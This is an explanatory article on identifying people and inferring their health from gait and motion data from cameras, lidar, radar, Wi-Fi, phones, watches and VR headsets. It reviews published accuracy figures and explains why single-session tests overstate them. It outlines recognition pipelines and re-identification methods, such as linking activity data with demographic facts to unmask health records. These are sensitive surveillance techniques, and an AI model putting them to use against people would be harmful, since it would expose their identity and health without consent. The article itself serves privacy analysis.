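# Health inferred from gait and motion data: accuracy, law and misuse

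## What does the way a person walks give away, and who records it?

Gait is the way a person walks, including speed, rhythm, symmetry, posture and arm swing. It differs enough between people to help identify them. It also changes with illness, injury and age, which is why doctors have long examined it. Cameras, phones, watches, virtual-reality headsets and some radio equipment now record it too, mostly for security, fitness or entertainment. Such records are called motion data, whichever sensor makes them.

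When someone carries an iPhone in a trouser pocket just to count their daily steps, the phone also automatically stores their walking speed, how uneven their walk is between left and right, and how much of the time both feet are on the ground, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. It uses such measurements to calculate a "walking steadiness" score, and can warn the owner of a raised risk of falling in the next 12 months. Apple adds that its phones and watches "aren't medical devices". The same movements may also distinguish the owner from other people and show signs of an illness that no doctor has yet looked for.

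### The gait cycle

Clinicians describe walking as a cycle that begins when one heel strikes the ground and ends when the same heel strikes again. That foot is on the ground for about 60% of the cycle (the stance phase) and moves forward through the air for the other 40% (the swing phase). The stance phases of the two legs overlap, so both feet are on the ground together twice in every cycle. *Gait disorders in adults and the elderly* (Pirker and Katzenschlager, 2016), a review for clinicians, puts each of these periods of "double support" at roughly 10–12% of the cycle.

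A step runs from the contact of one foot to the contact of the other, and two steps make a stride, or one full cycle. Cadence is the number of steps per minute, and speed is step length multiplied by cadence. Steps of 0.7 metres at 120 a minute give 84 metres a minute, or 1.4 metres per second, which is about the preferred pace of a healthy adult under 60. A person can therefore slow down by taking shorter steps or by taking fewer steps per minute. Ageing mostly shortens the step and leaves cadence unchanged, so a record of both step length and cadence holds more information than speed alone.

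Walking depends on many parts of the body, and a problem in any of them can affect a person's gait. The eyes, the inner ear and the sense of limb position supply information about where the body is. Areas of the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, brain stem and cerebellum combine that information and select a pattern of movement. Nerves carry the signal to the muscles, which move the joints, while the heart and lungs sustain the effort. Depression is associated with slower walking, and anxiety can make a person overcautious. Sedatives and other drugs can disturb gait, sometimes suddenly. Older people take shorter and wider-set steps even when they seem healthy. Gait also varies for reasons unrelated to health. Pirker and Katzenschlager mention that people in large cities walk faster than people in the countryside.

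Some signs have a well-understood cause. Parkinson's disease makes movement slow and muscles rigid, and in most patients it begins on one side of the body. The arm on that side swings less than the other, and the leg may drag slightly. As the disease advances, the steps shorten and the trunk stoops, and a patient who tries to hurry takes quicker steps instead of longer ones. A person with hip pain unknowingly leans the upper body towards the painful side while that leg bears their weight, which reduces the force on the joint. Pain lower in the leg, from an arthritic knee or a sprained ankle, makes the walker spend less time on that leg, which produces the familiar limp.

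Inferring the cause from the sign is much harder. Reduced arm swing also occurs in people who have become afraid of falling, often after a first fall, and in frontal lobe disorders that doctors sometimes mistake for Parkinson's. A stiff, bent spine can look like the Parkinson's stoop. A healthy person on an icy pavement widens their stance, shortens their steps, slows down and stoops. In old age, several causes commonly act at once. A clinician deals with this by taking a history and examining the patient, but a camera or an app usually records only the walk.

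### What the sensors capture

Closed-circuit television is the most familiar recorder of gait. Before analysing the footage, software usually extracts the walker's silhouette, the outline of the body in each frame, or estimates the positions of joints such as the hip, knee and ankle and follows them over time. A silhouette leaves out the face and the colour of the clothes, but it keeps body shape along with movement. Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGait*, caution that it is not always clear how much a system that claims to recognise people by gait relies on other physical traits.

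Ordinary video has several possible replacements. To compare them, Todt and colleagues recorded the same walkers with eight kinds of sensor at once:

- Video cameras served as the baseline.
- Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in view, which gives a body surface instead of a photograph.
- Near-infrared cameras work like night vision and need an infrared lamp. Long-wave infrared cameras pick up the heat that the body gives off. People call both "thermal", although they capture different things.
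- Lidar (which uses laser light) and millimetre-wave radar return clouds of points in space. Radar's cloud is far sparser.
- Wi-Fi sensing, which accounts for the last two of the eight, uses the fact that a body alters the radio waves passing between two devices. One version measures the altered signal directly. The other collects the feedback that devices send to the router to help it aim its transmissions, and the researchers gathered this with a receiver that had not joined the network.

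Researchers and vendors have promoted several of these sensors as friendlier to privacy than video, a claim that Todt and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Phones and watches measure movement from the body itself, mainly with an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes many times a second. Each footfall jolts the device, so a walk appears as a repeating wave. The spacing of the wave gives the cadence, and its shape depends on how the person moves and where the device sits. A phone in a pocket tracks the hips and thighs, while a watch tracks one arm. Other measures, such as step length, need a model of the body. Apple's *Measuring Walking Quality Through iPhone Mobility Metrics* (2021) describes how the phone estimates step length from cadence, speed and the height the owner has entered. The phone's estimates cover only steady walking on flat ground, and its speed estimate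 works best when the phone is close to the body.

Headsets record a different set of movements. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on headset motion data, lists those of the head, eyes, face, hands and whole body. A headset needs much of this data to redraw the scene whenever the wearer turns or reaches. The device's maker receives the raw data, and apps receive part of it. Other users can film the wearer's avatar, the cartoon figure that copies their movements, and recover the motion from the film. Anyone who obtains stored logs or a published dataset also has the motion data.

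People choose whether to carry a phone, a watch or a headset, but they can do little about the camera above a shop door or the router in a café except stay away. Even choosing to carry a device doesn't mean agreeing to let apps read its motion data. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Privacy Implications of Accelerometer Data* (2019), apps on both iOS and Android could at that time read the accelerometer without asking or notifying the user.

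### Three inferences from one walk

A recording of a person walking can support three different kinds of conclusion. The first is the person's identity, which gait recognition looks for by comparing the walk with stored examples. The second is personal attributes such as age, sex and weight. The third is health, including whether the person is ill and perhaps with what.

All three work in much the same way. A model turns the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar recordings lie close together. To identify someone, the system looks for the nearest stored embedding with a name attached. To guess sex or illness, it looks for the features that separated men from women, or patients from healthy people, in its training examples. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that a developer can often keep the data and the learning method and change only the labels. *The Gait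 Signature of Frailty* (2026), a clinical project, did something similar with video. It cut silhouettes from film of patients and adapted models first trained for gait recognition.

Identifying a person by gait requires an earlier recording of that person, but inferring their health requires only enough labelled recordings of other people with and without the disease. A system can therefore give a health score to a stranger it has never recorded. Attributes such as age also confound the health inference. Age changes gait and many diseases become more common with age, so a model that seems to detect illness may in part be detecting old age.

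Gait data can do more harm when it reveals both identity and health than when it reveals only one, though this is inferred from how people could use the information and is not a measured effect. If a shopping centre learns that one visitor in twenty walks with a limp, it might add benches, and no visitor is worse off. If it learns that a named person came in on Tuesday, that is intrusive but discloses nothing about the person's body. Once the limp is linked to a name, an employer or insurer can act on it against that person. Identification also lets an observer link walks from different months, and a decline from someone's normal pace may reveal more about their health than one slow walk, which could be due to a heavy bag.

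Removing names from gait data offers less protection than it does for many other kinds of data, because a person's walk can help to re-identify them. Re-identification means linking a record that has been stripped of its name to a name or to another record. Illness can make this easier, since few people share an unusual limp. *Forensic human image identification using medical indicators* includes gait disorders among the medical signs that investigators can use to identify a person in an image.

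### What makes a health inference incidental

An incidental health inference means learning or guessing something about a person's health from data collected for another purpose. "Incidental" refers to the purpose of the recording, so the inference itself can be deliberate. For example, a company that searches old security footage for signs of Parkinson's is making an incidental inference, because the cameras were there to catch thieves.

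The "timed up and go" test is a medical gait test in which a patient stands up from a chair, walks three metres, turns, walks back and sits down while someone times it. The patient knows that the test is about the risk of falling and can refuse. A professional who knows the patient's history interprets the time and can order further tests if it looks bad. Research volunteers also take part knowingly. The people who helped Apple develop its walking measures agreed to the use of their data, in studies that an ethics board had approved, and walked across a pressure-sensing mat with phones attached to them. By contrast, Apple describes the finished feature as "passive", meaning that it works while the owner does other things.

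The iPhone's steadiness warning is not fully incidental, because Apple openly describes it as a health feature and the result goes to the owner. It would be fully incidental if a game or shopping app drew the same conclusion from the same sensor and kept it.

The problem predates current devices. FIDIS's *Additional and in some cases health related information in biometrics* noted, while an earlier European data protection law was still in force, that raw biometric recordings often contain health information nobody set out to collect. In the law review article *Emergent Medical Data*, Marks (2021) uses the title phrase for health information that artificial intelligence infers from people's digital traces. He objects that organisations can extract this information without people's knowledge or consent, and that there is little evidence that such profiling works. The two objections concern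 different risks, since both correct and incorrect inferences about someone's health can harm them.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Whether the guesses are right depends on which measure of accuracy a researcher reports, and the common measures answer different questions.

The usual measure of identification is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the closest stored match is the right person. If a gym searches for 100 members by their walk and the top match is correct for 80 of them, rank-1 accuracy is 80%. The figure means little without the size of the stored list. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that 50% accuracy is no better than chance with two candidates but extraordinary with 55,000.

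A cross-session test uses one day's recordings to train a system and another day's to test it. Suppose a woman walks past a camera ten times on Monday in the same boots and long coat. A system trained on five of those walks and tested on the other five may succeed by matching the coat. Testing it on her walks from Thursday, in trainers, shows whether it can recognise her. Most gait datasets allow only single-day testing, which Todt and colleagues regard as unrealistic for this reason.

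Health models usually give each person a score. Researchers often summarise a model's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random ill person above a random healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two ill people score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.2. The ill person scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy person, so the AUROC is 0.75.

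The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which is the share of the tested group that has the condition. Pirker and Katzenschlager put gait disorders of all kinds at around 10% of people in their sixties and more than 60% of those over 80, so the base rate for the same test would be much lower in a walking club for the newly retired than in a care home.

Positive predictive value is the share of people flagged by a test who have the condition. If an app flags 40 people for Parkinson's and 10 of them have it, the value is 25% and the other 30 are false alarms. For a given test, this share falls as the condition gets rarer, so a model with a high AUROC can still flag mostly people who don't have the condition.

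## How reliably can cameras and radio sensors identify someone by their walk?

Gait recognition is far more accurate when the recordings being compared were made minutes apart than when they were made months apart. In a laboratory comparison of 199 people, cameras identified the right person almost every time when the stored recording came from the same visit, but at best about three times in four when it came from another month. The accuracy of Wi-Fi sensors fell from 99% to about 2%. On footage from a supermarket and a large public area, the best systems now rank the right person first in about 85% of searches, but each person's recordings in that footage also come from a single session.

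### From outline to ranked list

Most systems start from the silhouette. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenGait*, built a deliberately plain system of this kind, GaitBase, which other researchers have since used as a baseline. It gets from a video to a ranked list of people in six steps:

1. Software separates the walker from the background in every frame and shrinks the outline to a black-and-white image 64 pixels high and 44 wide. All figures end up the same height, so the image shows the body's proportions but not how tall the person is.
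2. A neural network scans each image with small filters and records where each filter finds its pattern, for example an edge at a certain slant. This gives a coarse map of features for every frame.
3. The system pools these maps over time. At each point it keeps only the strongest response from any frame, so a walk of any length becomes a single map.
4. It cuts that map into horizontal strips, from the head down to the feet, and condenses each strip into a list of numbers. Later systems commonly use 16 strips.
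5. A separate final layer for each strip turns its list into one part of the embedding.
6. To search, the system measures the distance between the new embedding and each stored one, strip by strip, averages the results and ranks the stored people from nearest to farthest.

The strongest response in the third step is the same whatever order the frames come in, so a shuffled video of a walk would produce the same embedding as the original. GaitBase therefore compares the postures a person passes through, but not how one posture leads to the next. Many newer systems add filters that span several neighbouring frames.

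The network first has to learn which differences between outlines matter. Fan and colleagues trained it on labelled walks (18,940 from 3,000 people in one dataset) and added two measures of error, known as losses.

The triplet loss compares three recordings, two of the same person and one of somebody else. It is zero if the first recording is closer to its match than to the other person's recording by at least a set margin, here 0.2. Otherwise, training adjusts the network to pull the matching pair together and push the third recording away. For example, if two recordings of Anna are 0.5 apart and one of Ben is 0.6 from the first of them, the difference is 0.1. The loss is the margin minus that difference, which is also 0.1.

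The cross-entropy loss trains the model to name the person walking. A temporary classifier divides probability among the people in the training set, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right person. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%. The classifier isn't needed after training because the tests involve different people.

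Both losses reward anything that distinguishes the people in the training footage. If nobody in the footage changes their coat, coats are as useful as strides for telling people apart. A network learns to ignore clothing, bags or camera angle only to the extent that these vary for the same person in the footage.

### Results on footage from real cameras

For years researchers tested mainly on laboratory recordings, and high scores there did not reliably predict accuracy elsewhere. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, one earlier method reached 98.0% rank-1 accuracy on CASIA-B, a dataset in which 50 test subjects walked a set course, but 11.7% on Gait3D, which uses supermarket surveillance footage and tests on 1,000 people. GaitBase's accuracy fell less, from 97.6% to 64.6%. It scored 60.1% on GREW, which uses footage from 882 cameras in a large public area and tests on 6,000 people.

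Accuracy has since risen. In *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW using only silhouettes. They designed filters that respond alike to mirrored, tilted and rescaled outlines, because walking the other way roughly mirrors a silhouette, an angled camera tilts it, and a thick coat rescales it. On both datasets, the right person was among the first five matches in 89.9% of searches, which may be the more relevant figure if a human investigator checks the list.

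Systems that use richer inputs score higher still. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws an estimated skeleton onto each silhouette and combines the result with a map that labels the parts of the body. It scored 85.6% on Gait3D with this input. In the paper's comparison, an earlier system that uses silhouettes and skeletons together had the highest GREW score, 85.8%.

These scores depend on training and testing with footage from the same source. When Wang and colleagues trained their system on GREW and tested it on Gait3D, accuracy was 34.6%, less than half its accuracy when trained on Gait3D. Training on Gait3D and testing on GREW gave 36.9%. Someone who installs a ready-made system in a new building might see a similar drop unless they retrain it on local recordings. A vendor with a much larger private collection of gait recordings could perhaps avoid some of the drop.

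Todt and colleagues list both Gait3D and GREW as single-session datasets, so a shopper in Gait3D mostly wears the same clothes in the stored recording and the one being matched to it. An accuracy of 77% or 85% therefore mainly measures how well a system can follow somebody from one camera to the next during a visit, and is weak evidence that it could recognise the same shopper next month.

Yongzhen Huang, who co-authored both *OpenGait* and Wang and colleagues' paper, is affiliated with Watrix, a Beijing gait-recognition company. However, Fan and colleagues published their code, and other groups have run GaitBase on their own recordings.

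### Large galleries and strangers

Each person added to a system's gallery, the set of stored recordings it searches, is another chance for a wrong recording to match more closely than the right one. This helps explain why an older radar method did far worse on data from Todt and colleagues than its inventors had reported. The inventors reported 90% accuracy among 10 people and 80% among 20. Todt and colleagues got 81% and 73% with groups of those sizes from the best viewpoint, but only 23% from that viewpoint among all 199 people. One Wi-Fi method fell from 87.5% among six people to 35% among 199.

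Accuracy depends on more than gallery size. Wang and colleagues scored higher on GREW than on Gait3D although the GREW test has six times as many people, perhaps because GREW also supplies far more people to train on. But GREW's gallery of 6,000 people is still small. Face recognition identifies people robustly even among millions, according to Todt and colleagues.

In all these tests, the right person is in the gallery and the system only has to rank them first. A shop checking for banned customers has a harder problem, because most people who pass its camera are not in the gallery, yet the system can still find a nearest match for each of them. The shop therefore needs a threshold, a distance beyond which the system reports no match. A stricter threshold flags fewer strangers but is more likely to miss a banned customer who is wearing a new coat.

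False alarms also become more likely as the gallery grows. Suppose a stranger's walk falls within the threshold of any given stored person once in 1,000 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the stranger has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>) of matching at least one of 100 stored people, and a 63% chance with 1,000.

Researchers call a test that includes strangers an open-set test. Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both report rank-1 accuracy and other ranking measures for Gait3D and GREW. These measures can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, so a rank-1 accuracy of 81% does not mean that 81% of a shop's alarms would be right.

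### Changed clothes

The CCPG dataset, which focuses on clothing, has more than 16,000 recordings of 200 people who changed their whole outfit, only the top, only the lower half or only a bag. Training uses half of the people, which leaves only 100 for testing.

| What changed | Wang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bag only | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| Top only | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| Lower half only | 81.9% | 86.4% |
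| Whole outfit | 78.4% | 84.3% |

The second set of results comes from *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which also used silhouettes. In both studies, accuracy was seven to nine percentage points lower when people wore a completely new outfit than when they carried a new bag. The drop is modest, but these networks were trained on people who changed clothes. When Wang and colleagues trained on Gait3D instead, their system identified only 15.5% of the CCPG walkers in new outfits.

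The rules of the test can affect scores more than a change of clothes does. The results in the table exclude comparisons between recordings from the same camera view. CCPG also has a second protocol, taken from research on matching people by appearance. Under that protocol, Wang and colleagues' system scores 91.8% for a whole new outfit, instead of 78.4%.

Accuracy falls much more in harder conditions. On SUSTech1K, an outdoor dataset of 1,050 people, Huang and colleagues' system identified 91.4% of normal walks, 64.8% of those with changed clothing and 29.6% of those at night. Clean outlines are presumably hard to get from ordinary video in the dark. Its accuracy was only 41.5% on CCGR-MINI, a dataset that combines 53 walking conditions with 33 camera views, some from steeply above.

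Recognition from colour video is much more accurate. In *Identity World Model*, Ye, Narayan and Patel (2026) report 92.3% accuracy on CCPG when people change their whole outfit, and 89.2% on CCGR-MINI. They used an image editor to picture each person in the training data in plain grey clothes, from the side and from behind. They then trained a network to predict the features of such pictures from unedited video. Because the system uses the whole person, including a close-up of the head, its scores do not measure the accuracy of gait alone.

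### The same people months apart

Recognising someone who has changed clothes within one session is a different test from recognising them several months later. Todt and colleagues recorded 199 people in a laboratory in November 2024 and invited all of them to return in February and March 2025. Of these, 36 took part in two sessions and 28 in all three, so only 64 people were recorded in more than one month.

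The eight kinds of sensor recorded each walk from four positions. One set stood at hip height, side-on to the walking path, and the others hung 2.2 metres above the floor, like ceiling-mounted surveillance cameras. The Wi-Fi equipment stood in slightly different places. Each session had 120 walks, in which participants walked normally, walked as if late for a meeting, carried a backpack, carried a crate of bottles or passed through a turnstile.

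For the single-session test, the researchers trained each system on 70% of a person's walks from one visit, used 10% for tuning and tested it on the remaining 20%. For the cross-session test, they held back everything from the second session and trained on the other two. They tried up to six recognition methods for each sensor and ran each experiment five times. The table shows the best average for each sensor, whichever method and position produced it.

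| Sensor | Within one session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Depth camera | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Video camera | 100.0% | 73.2% |
| Long-wave infrared camera | 100.0% | 71.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| Wi-Fi (altered signal) | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| Wi-Fi (device feedback) | 99.3% | 1.2% |

A random guess among 199 people would be right about 0.5% of the time. Radar was somewhat more accurate across sessions, but not accurate enough to be useful.

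Lidar and depth cameras identified people across sessions at least as well as video did, which weakens the case for replacing video with another imaging sensor to protect privacy. Todt and colleagues suggest this is because the methods reduce every recording to an outline and so ignore the extra detail in video. A method that used the colour images might identify people more accurately from video than from the other sensors.

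Choosing the best result for each sensor makes the technology look more accurate than it is. With video from the hip-height position, accuracy across sessions ranged from 11.5% to 58.6%, depending on the method. Results on public datasets don't reliably show which method to choose. DeepGaitV2, a newer system, scored higher than GaitBase on Gait3D (74.4% to 64.6%) but lower in this hip-height test (48.7% to 58.6%).

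The study also had only 64 participants, so the uncertainty on a figure near 75% could be as much as ten percentage points either way, and the order of the leading sensors means little. The participants were 23 years old on average, and all could walk without aid. The researchers asked them to avoid loose clothing and high heels and had them walk one at a time in an empty laboratory, which probably made recognition easier. But Todt and colleagues point out that people of similar age and build are harder to tell apart than a mixed crowd, so the study may underestimate the risk.

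The study included nobody with a walking impairment, so it doesn't show how illness affects recognition. A worsening disease, for example, might make an old recording useless.

### Why Wi-Fi identification looked nearly perfect

The Wi-Fi figures are surprising because an earlier study by three of the MultiGait researchers, *BFId* (2025), reported close to 100% accuracy for 197 people. It used only the feedback that devices send to the router. If that accuracy held in daily life, any café with a router could recognise its customers, including those without their phones.

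However, BFId recorded everyone in a single session. Todt and colleagues applied the same method to their new recordings of device feedback and again got 97–99% accuracy within a session, but about 1% across sessions.

A single-session study can produce such a figure without any recognition of walking, just as a camera system can succeed by matching a coat. A Wi-Fi system can also identify people by the state of the room during their visit. Radio waves bounce off walls and furniture, so the signal can carry traces of where everything stood, the exact angle of the antennas and any slow drift in the equipment. If someone left a door ajar while Ben was there, all of his recorded walks would contain the effect of the open door. A model could then identify Ben by that effect, and fail when he came back in February and the door was shut.

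That mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Most radar and Wi-Fi methods learn to link a signal directly to a name, whereas most camera methods learn to compare recordings with one another. Todt and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that methods using a direct link may learn the circumstances of the session along with the person. They leave open whether better methods would solve the problem or whether the radio signal contains nothing about a person that stays stable for months.

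These tests show that a Wi-Fi receiver can tell people apart if it recorded them shortly before in the same room, which is a narrower claim than the headline figure suggests. They have not yet shown that it can recognise a visitor who returns weeks later. The short-term ability could still be useful for surveillance, such as detecting that the same unnamed visitor crossed a lobby five times in an afternoon.

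### Walking, body shape or clothing?

The drop between sessions suggests that camera systems, too, rely partly on temporary features. They still identified most people months later, so something in the outline persists, which could be the way people move or simply their build.

*MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came close to separating pose and movement from body shape. It used ordinary video to estimate how the joints of the body and hands were bent in each frame, expressed this as 184 numbers, and discarded the body's outline, bone lengths and bulk. On CCPG, averaged over the four kinds of clothing change, the joint estimates alone identified 68.2% of walkers, silhouettes alone 83.3%, and the two together 90.0%. Pose and movement are therefore enough to recognise many people among 100 candidates, though the outline is more informative and each contains information the other lacks.

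Joint positions reflect posture as well as movement, so a habitual stoop shows up even when a person stands still. When Duan and colleagues removed the part of their network that follows changes over time, accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.0%. Much of the information apparently lies in which poses a person adopts, and less in how one pose leads to the next. Accuracy was 55.5% for the body without the hands, so the hands contributed more than one might expect. Some information about shape could also remain in the joint data, because another model estimates the joints from the video and its errors may vary with build or clothing.

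Comparisons between skeletons and silhouettes give mixed results. A skeleton records where the joints are, so it keeps limb proportions but not body girth. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the best skeleton-only system scored 77.4% on GREW, close to the 81.0% that Wang and colleagues achieved with silhouettes. On Gait3D, the same skeleton system scored 38.1%, about half the silhouette score. Poor skeleton estimates may explain part of the gap, because Fan and colleagues note that models of the human body often perform poorly on low-resolution footage.

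Current gait recognition relies on a mix of build, posture, movement and clothing, in proportions that vary with the dataset and the method. This matters for privacy because each cue lasts for a different length of time and reveals different things about a person.

Clothing is the least durable cue. A system that relies on it could follow an unnamed person through a shopping centre or a demonstration but would lose them once they changed clothes, so people can evade it fairly easily.

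Body shape lasts much longer, although weight gain or pregnancy can alter it. It remains visible when a person stands still, and blurring faces does not hide it. A rule that applied only to recognition by "walking pattern" might not cover identification by body shape, even in a product sold as gait recognition. Shape also reveals personal attributes. Todt and colleagues could infer a participant's gender with more than 90% accuracy from every type of camera they tested and from lidar.

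Movement is the cue most closely tied to health. Arm swing, step length and joint stiffness can help to distinguish one person from another, and doctors look at the same features for signs of disease. A system that identifies people by movement has to keep some of that information, so it is hard to remove either the medical or the identifying content while keeping the other. Movement is also the only one of these cues that the accelerometer in a phone or watch records, since it does not capture a person's outline.

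## How reliably can phone, watch and headset data identify the wearer?

As with cameras, worn devices identify people best when the two recordings are made close together in time. Using three minutes of walking per person, researchers picked the right wearer of a wrist sensor out of 100 people in 78% of searches when the reference and test data came from the same days, but in only 28% when the test data came from a different day. Headset motion identifies people much more reliably. It identified 94% of 55,541 players of one game, almost always from recordings made on different days. Coarse activity records seldom identify anyone by themselves, but they can when an attacker also knows facts such as the person's age, income and country of birth.

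### From acceleration to a signature

A sensor worn all day mostly records things other than walking. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, worked with data from a US national health survey, in which about 16,000 people wore an accelerometer on one wrist for a week. The device took 80 readings a second. Their method turns such a trace into a signature in four steps:

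1. Software compares the trace with the typical pattern of a stride and marks the stretches that match. The researchers kept only walks of at least ten seconds.
2. They combined the three axes into one number, the overall strength of the acceleration, which stays the same if the device rotates on the wrist. They then cut the walks into one-second windows. Other methods cut at each footfall and compare whole strides.
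3. Within each window, they paired every reading with the one 0.15 seconds earlier and counted the combinations on a 12-by-12 grid. For example, a reading of 1.1 g (1 g is the pull of gravity) that follows one of 0.9 g adds one to the cell for that combination. Repeating this with gaps of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds gives 3 × 144 = 432 numbers.
4. For each person, they trained a model to separate that person's walking from everyone else's. A new walk goes through all the models, and the person whose model gives the highest score ranks first.

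The signature comes from walking. When the researchers used random seconds of the day instead of walking, accuracy in the full sample fell from 34% to 0.1%.

| People and data | Same days mixed | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 3 minutes each | 78% | 28% |
| 100 people, 30 minutes each | 97% | 59% |
| Full sample, 3 minutes each | 41% | 5% |

The full sample was 13,367 people for the first test and 10,770 for the second, and the table gives the best result for each. In the "same days mixed" test, the researchers drew training and test seconds at random from the same pool, so a test second could come from the same walk as a training second, or even directly follow it. An attacker with two separate recordings faces a task closer to the second test, although both days in that test fell within one week. Koffman and colleagues suggest that mood, tiredness and the position of the device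 change a person's walk from day to day.

According to the paper's abstract, the right person was in the top 1% of candidates 96% of the time. With 13,367 people, the top 1% is about 134 names, and the 96% figure comes from the easier test. On different days, the best result was 32%. That is still far better than chance, and a shortlist can help someone who also knows the target's age and sex.

Small studies report higher accuracy. An earlier version of the method identified all 32 people in a dataset described in *Walking fingerprinting* (2023), but they had all walked about a kilometre along the same paved path, and the researchers knew exactly when they were walking.

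An attacker using this method needs raw traces, not step counts, for both the named and unnamed recordings, probably from the same part of the body. The attacker doesn't need a huge training database, because Koffman and colleagues found that a model for one person worked about as well when trained on 500 people as on all 13,367.

### Matching routines instead of walks

Many datasets contain only summaries, such as steps per day or activity per 20 minutes. These summaries leave out the motion of each step, so they can't be used to recognize someone's walk. They may still show a routine, such as when someone gets up, commutes and exercises.

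Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, tested whether routines can identify people. They used an earlier round of the same US survey, in which participants wore a sensor on the hip, and added up each person's activity in 20-minute blocks. A model learned from the records for Monday to Wednesday, each labelled with a number that stood in for a name. It then had to match the records for Thursday and Friday of the same week. The researchers also gave it six facts about each person: age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. The results for 4,720 adults were:

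| Information used | Correctly matched |
|---|---|
| Six personal facts, no activity data | 81% |
| Activity data only | 6% |
| Activity data, age and sex | 32% |
| Activity data and all six facts | 95% |

The paper's headline 95% figure is little evidence of how well activity data alone identifies people. The six facts accounted for most of the identifications, and activity data mainly helped to separate the few people who shared the same facts. The facts were effective because there were only 4,720 candidates. They would not single out 81% of Americans, since many people in a country of that size share any given combination.

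However, that number is realistic for some attackers. Na and colleagues imagine an employer whose wellness programme gives it workers' names, personal details and activity data. A healthcare organisation then gives the employer those workers' health records, with names removed but the same details and activity data included. The employer could match the two datasets and learn each worker's illnesses. It would need all six facts in both datasets and, going by this test, activity data from about the same time. The researchers did not test whether a person's activity data from one year would match their data from the next.

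Step counts over shorter intervals contain somewhat more information. In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) used the number of steps in each 15-second interval, which also shows cadence. The usable data came from 997 residents of a German city who wore a sensor on the thigh for a week. Models compared step counts from two days and judged whether both came from the same person. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.78.

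Picking one person out of a large group is harder than this test, in which half the pairs were two days from the same person. Suppose an attacker has one day of Anna's step counts and compares it with an unnamed day from each of the 997 participants, including Anna. With an AUROC of 0.78, about 22% of the 996 wrong candidates, or roughly 219 people, would on average score higher than she does. The attacker would also need pairs of days known to belong to the same person to train the model.

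All three teams used research sensors. Surma and colleagues argue that their sensor is a reasonable substitute for a phone in a pocket, but accuracy with ordinary phones and watches could be higher or lower.

### Identifying 55,541 headset users

A virtual-reality headset tracks the position and angle of the head and both hands, typically 60 to 144 times a second. Unlike an accelerometer, it therefore records the wearer's height and reach.

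The largest test used Beat Saber, a game in which players slice oncoming blocks in time to music. To appear on BeatLeader, an independent scoreboard, players upload a recording of their movements with their score. Nair, Guo and colleagues obtained about 2.7 million of these recordings, from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries, for *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023).

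For each slice, the researchers summarised how the player's head and hands moved in the second before and the second after. They added 22 details about the block and the cut so that the model could compare how different players respond to the same challenge. They trained the model on five minutes of play per person and tested it on separate sessions, almost always from another day. It identified the right player in 48% of searches using two seconds of movement, 73% using ten seconds and 94% using 100 seconds.

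The model identifies people partly by body size. The most important features reflected height and arm length, and the researchers estimate that these supply about 12 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 12 bits can distinguish about 4,000 people, but distinguishing 55,541 takes almost 16. The rest has to come mainly from how people move. Movement features accounted for 74% of the information the model used, and fixed body measurements for 23%.

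Beat Saber probably makes identification easier than most activities do. Players repeat the same few actions thousands of times, and practice seems to make each person's style more consistent. The model identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, but did much worse with those who had five or fewer. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for other apps, because it relies on details of the game.

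There is some evidence that the underlying signature carries over between games. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified people across five games with 78.5% accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 71 players walked, fought and solved puzzles in Half-Life: Alyx on two different days. Models identified players better from the acceleration of the head and hands than from their positions, which again suggests that movement matters as well as build.

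### How accuracy falls over weeks

Most players' recordings in the Beat Saber study came from several sessions, which makes it hard to tell how quickly a motion signature goes out of date. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, with 183 people who took a course in virtual reality. Participants met in small groups for about 30 minutes a week over eight weeks to talk and build things. The researchers gave their model only the speed and acceleration of the head and hands, so it could not measure a person's height directly.

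After training on one session per person, the model identified 79 of the 183 people (43%) from another part of that session, but only 20 (11%) from a different week. Accuracy then declined gradually as the gap between sessions grew. The model had an estimated 86% chance of scoring the right person above a randomly chosen other person after one week, and a 74% chance after seven. In a search among all 183, roughly 25 wrong people would therefore rank above the right one after one week, and 47 after seven.

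An attacker can offset much of this by collecting recordings from several days. When Miller and colleagues trained a model on the first six weeks of data and tested it on the last two, they identified 78% of people from two full sessions and 49% from about five minutes. Several short recordings from different weeks worked better than one long recording, presumably because the model could learn which habits persist.

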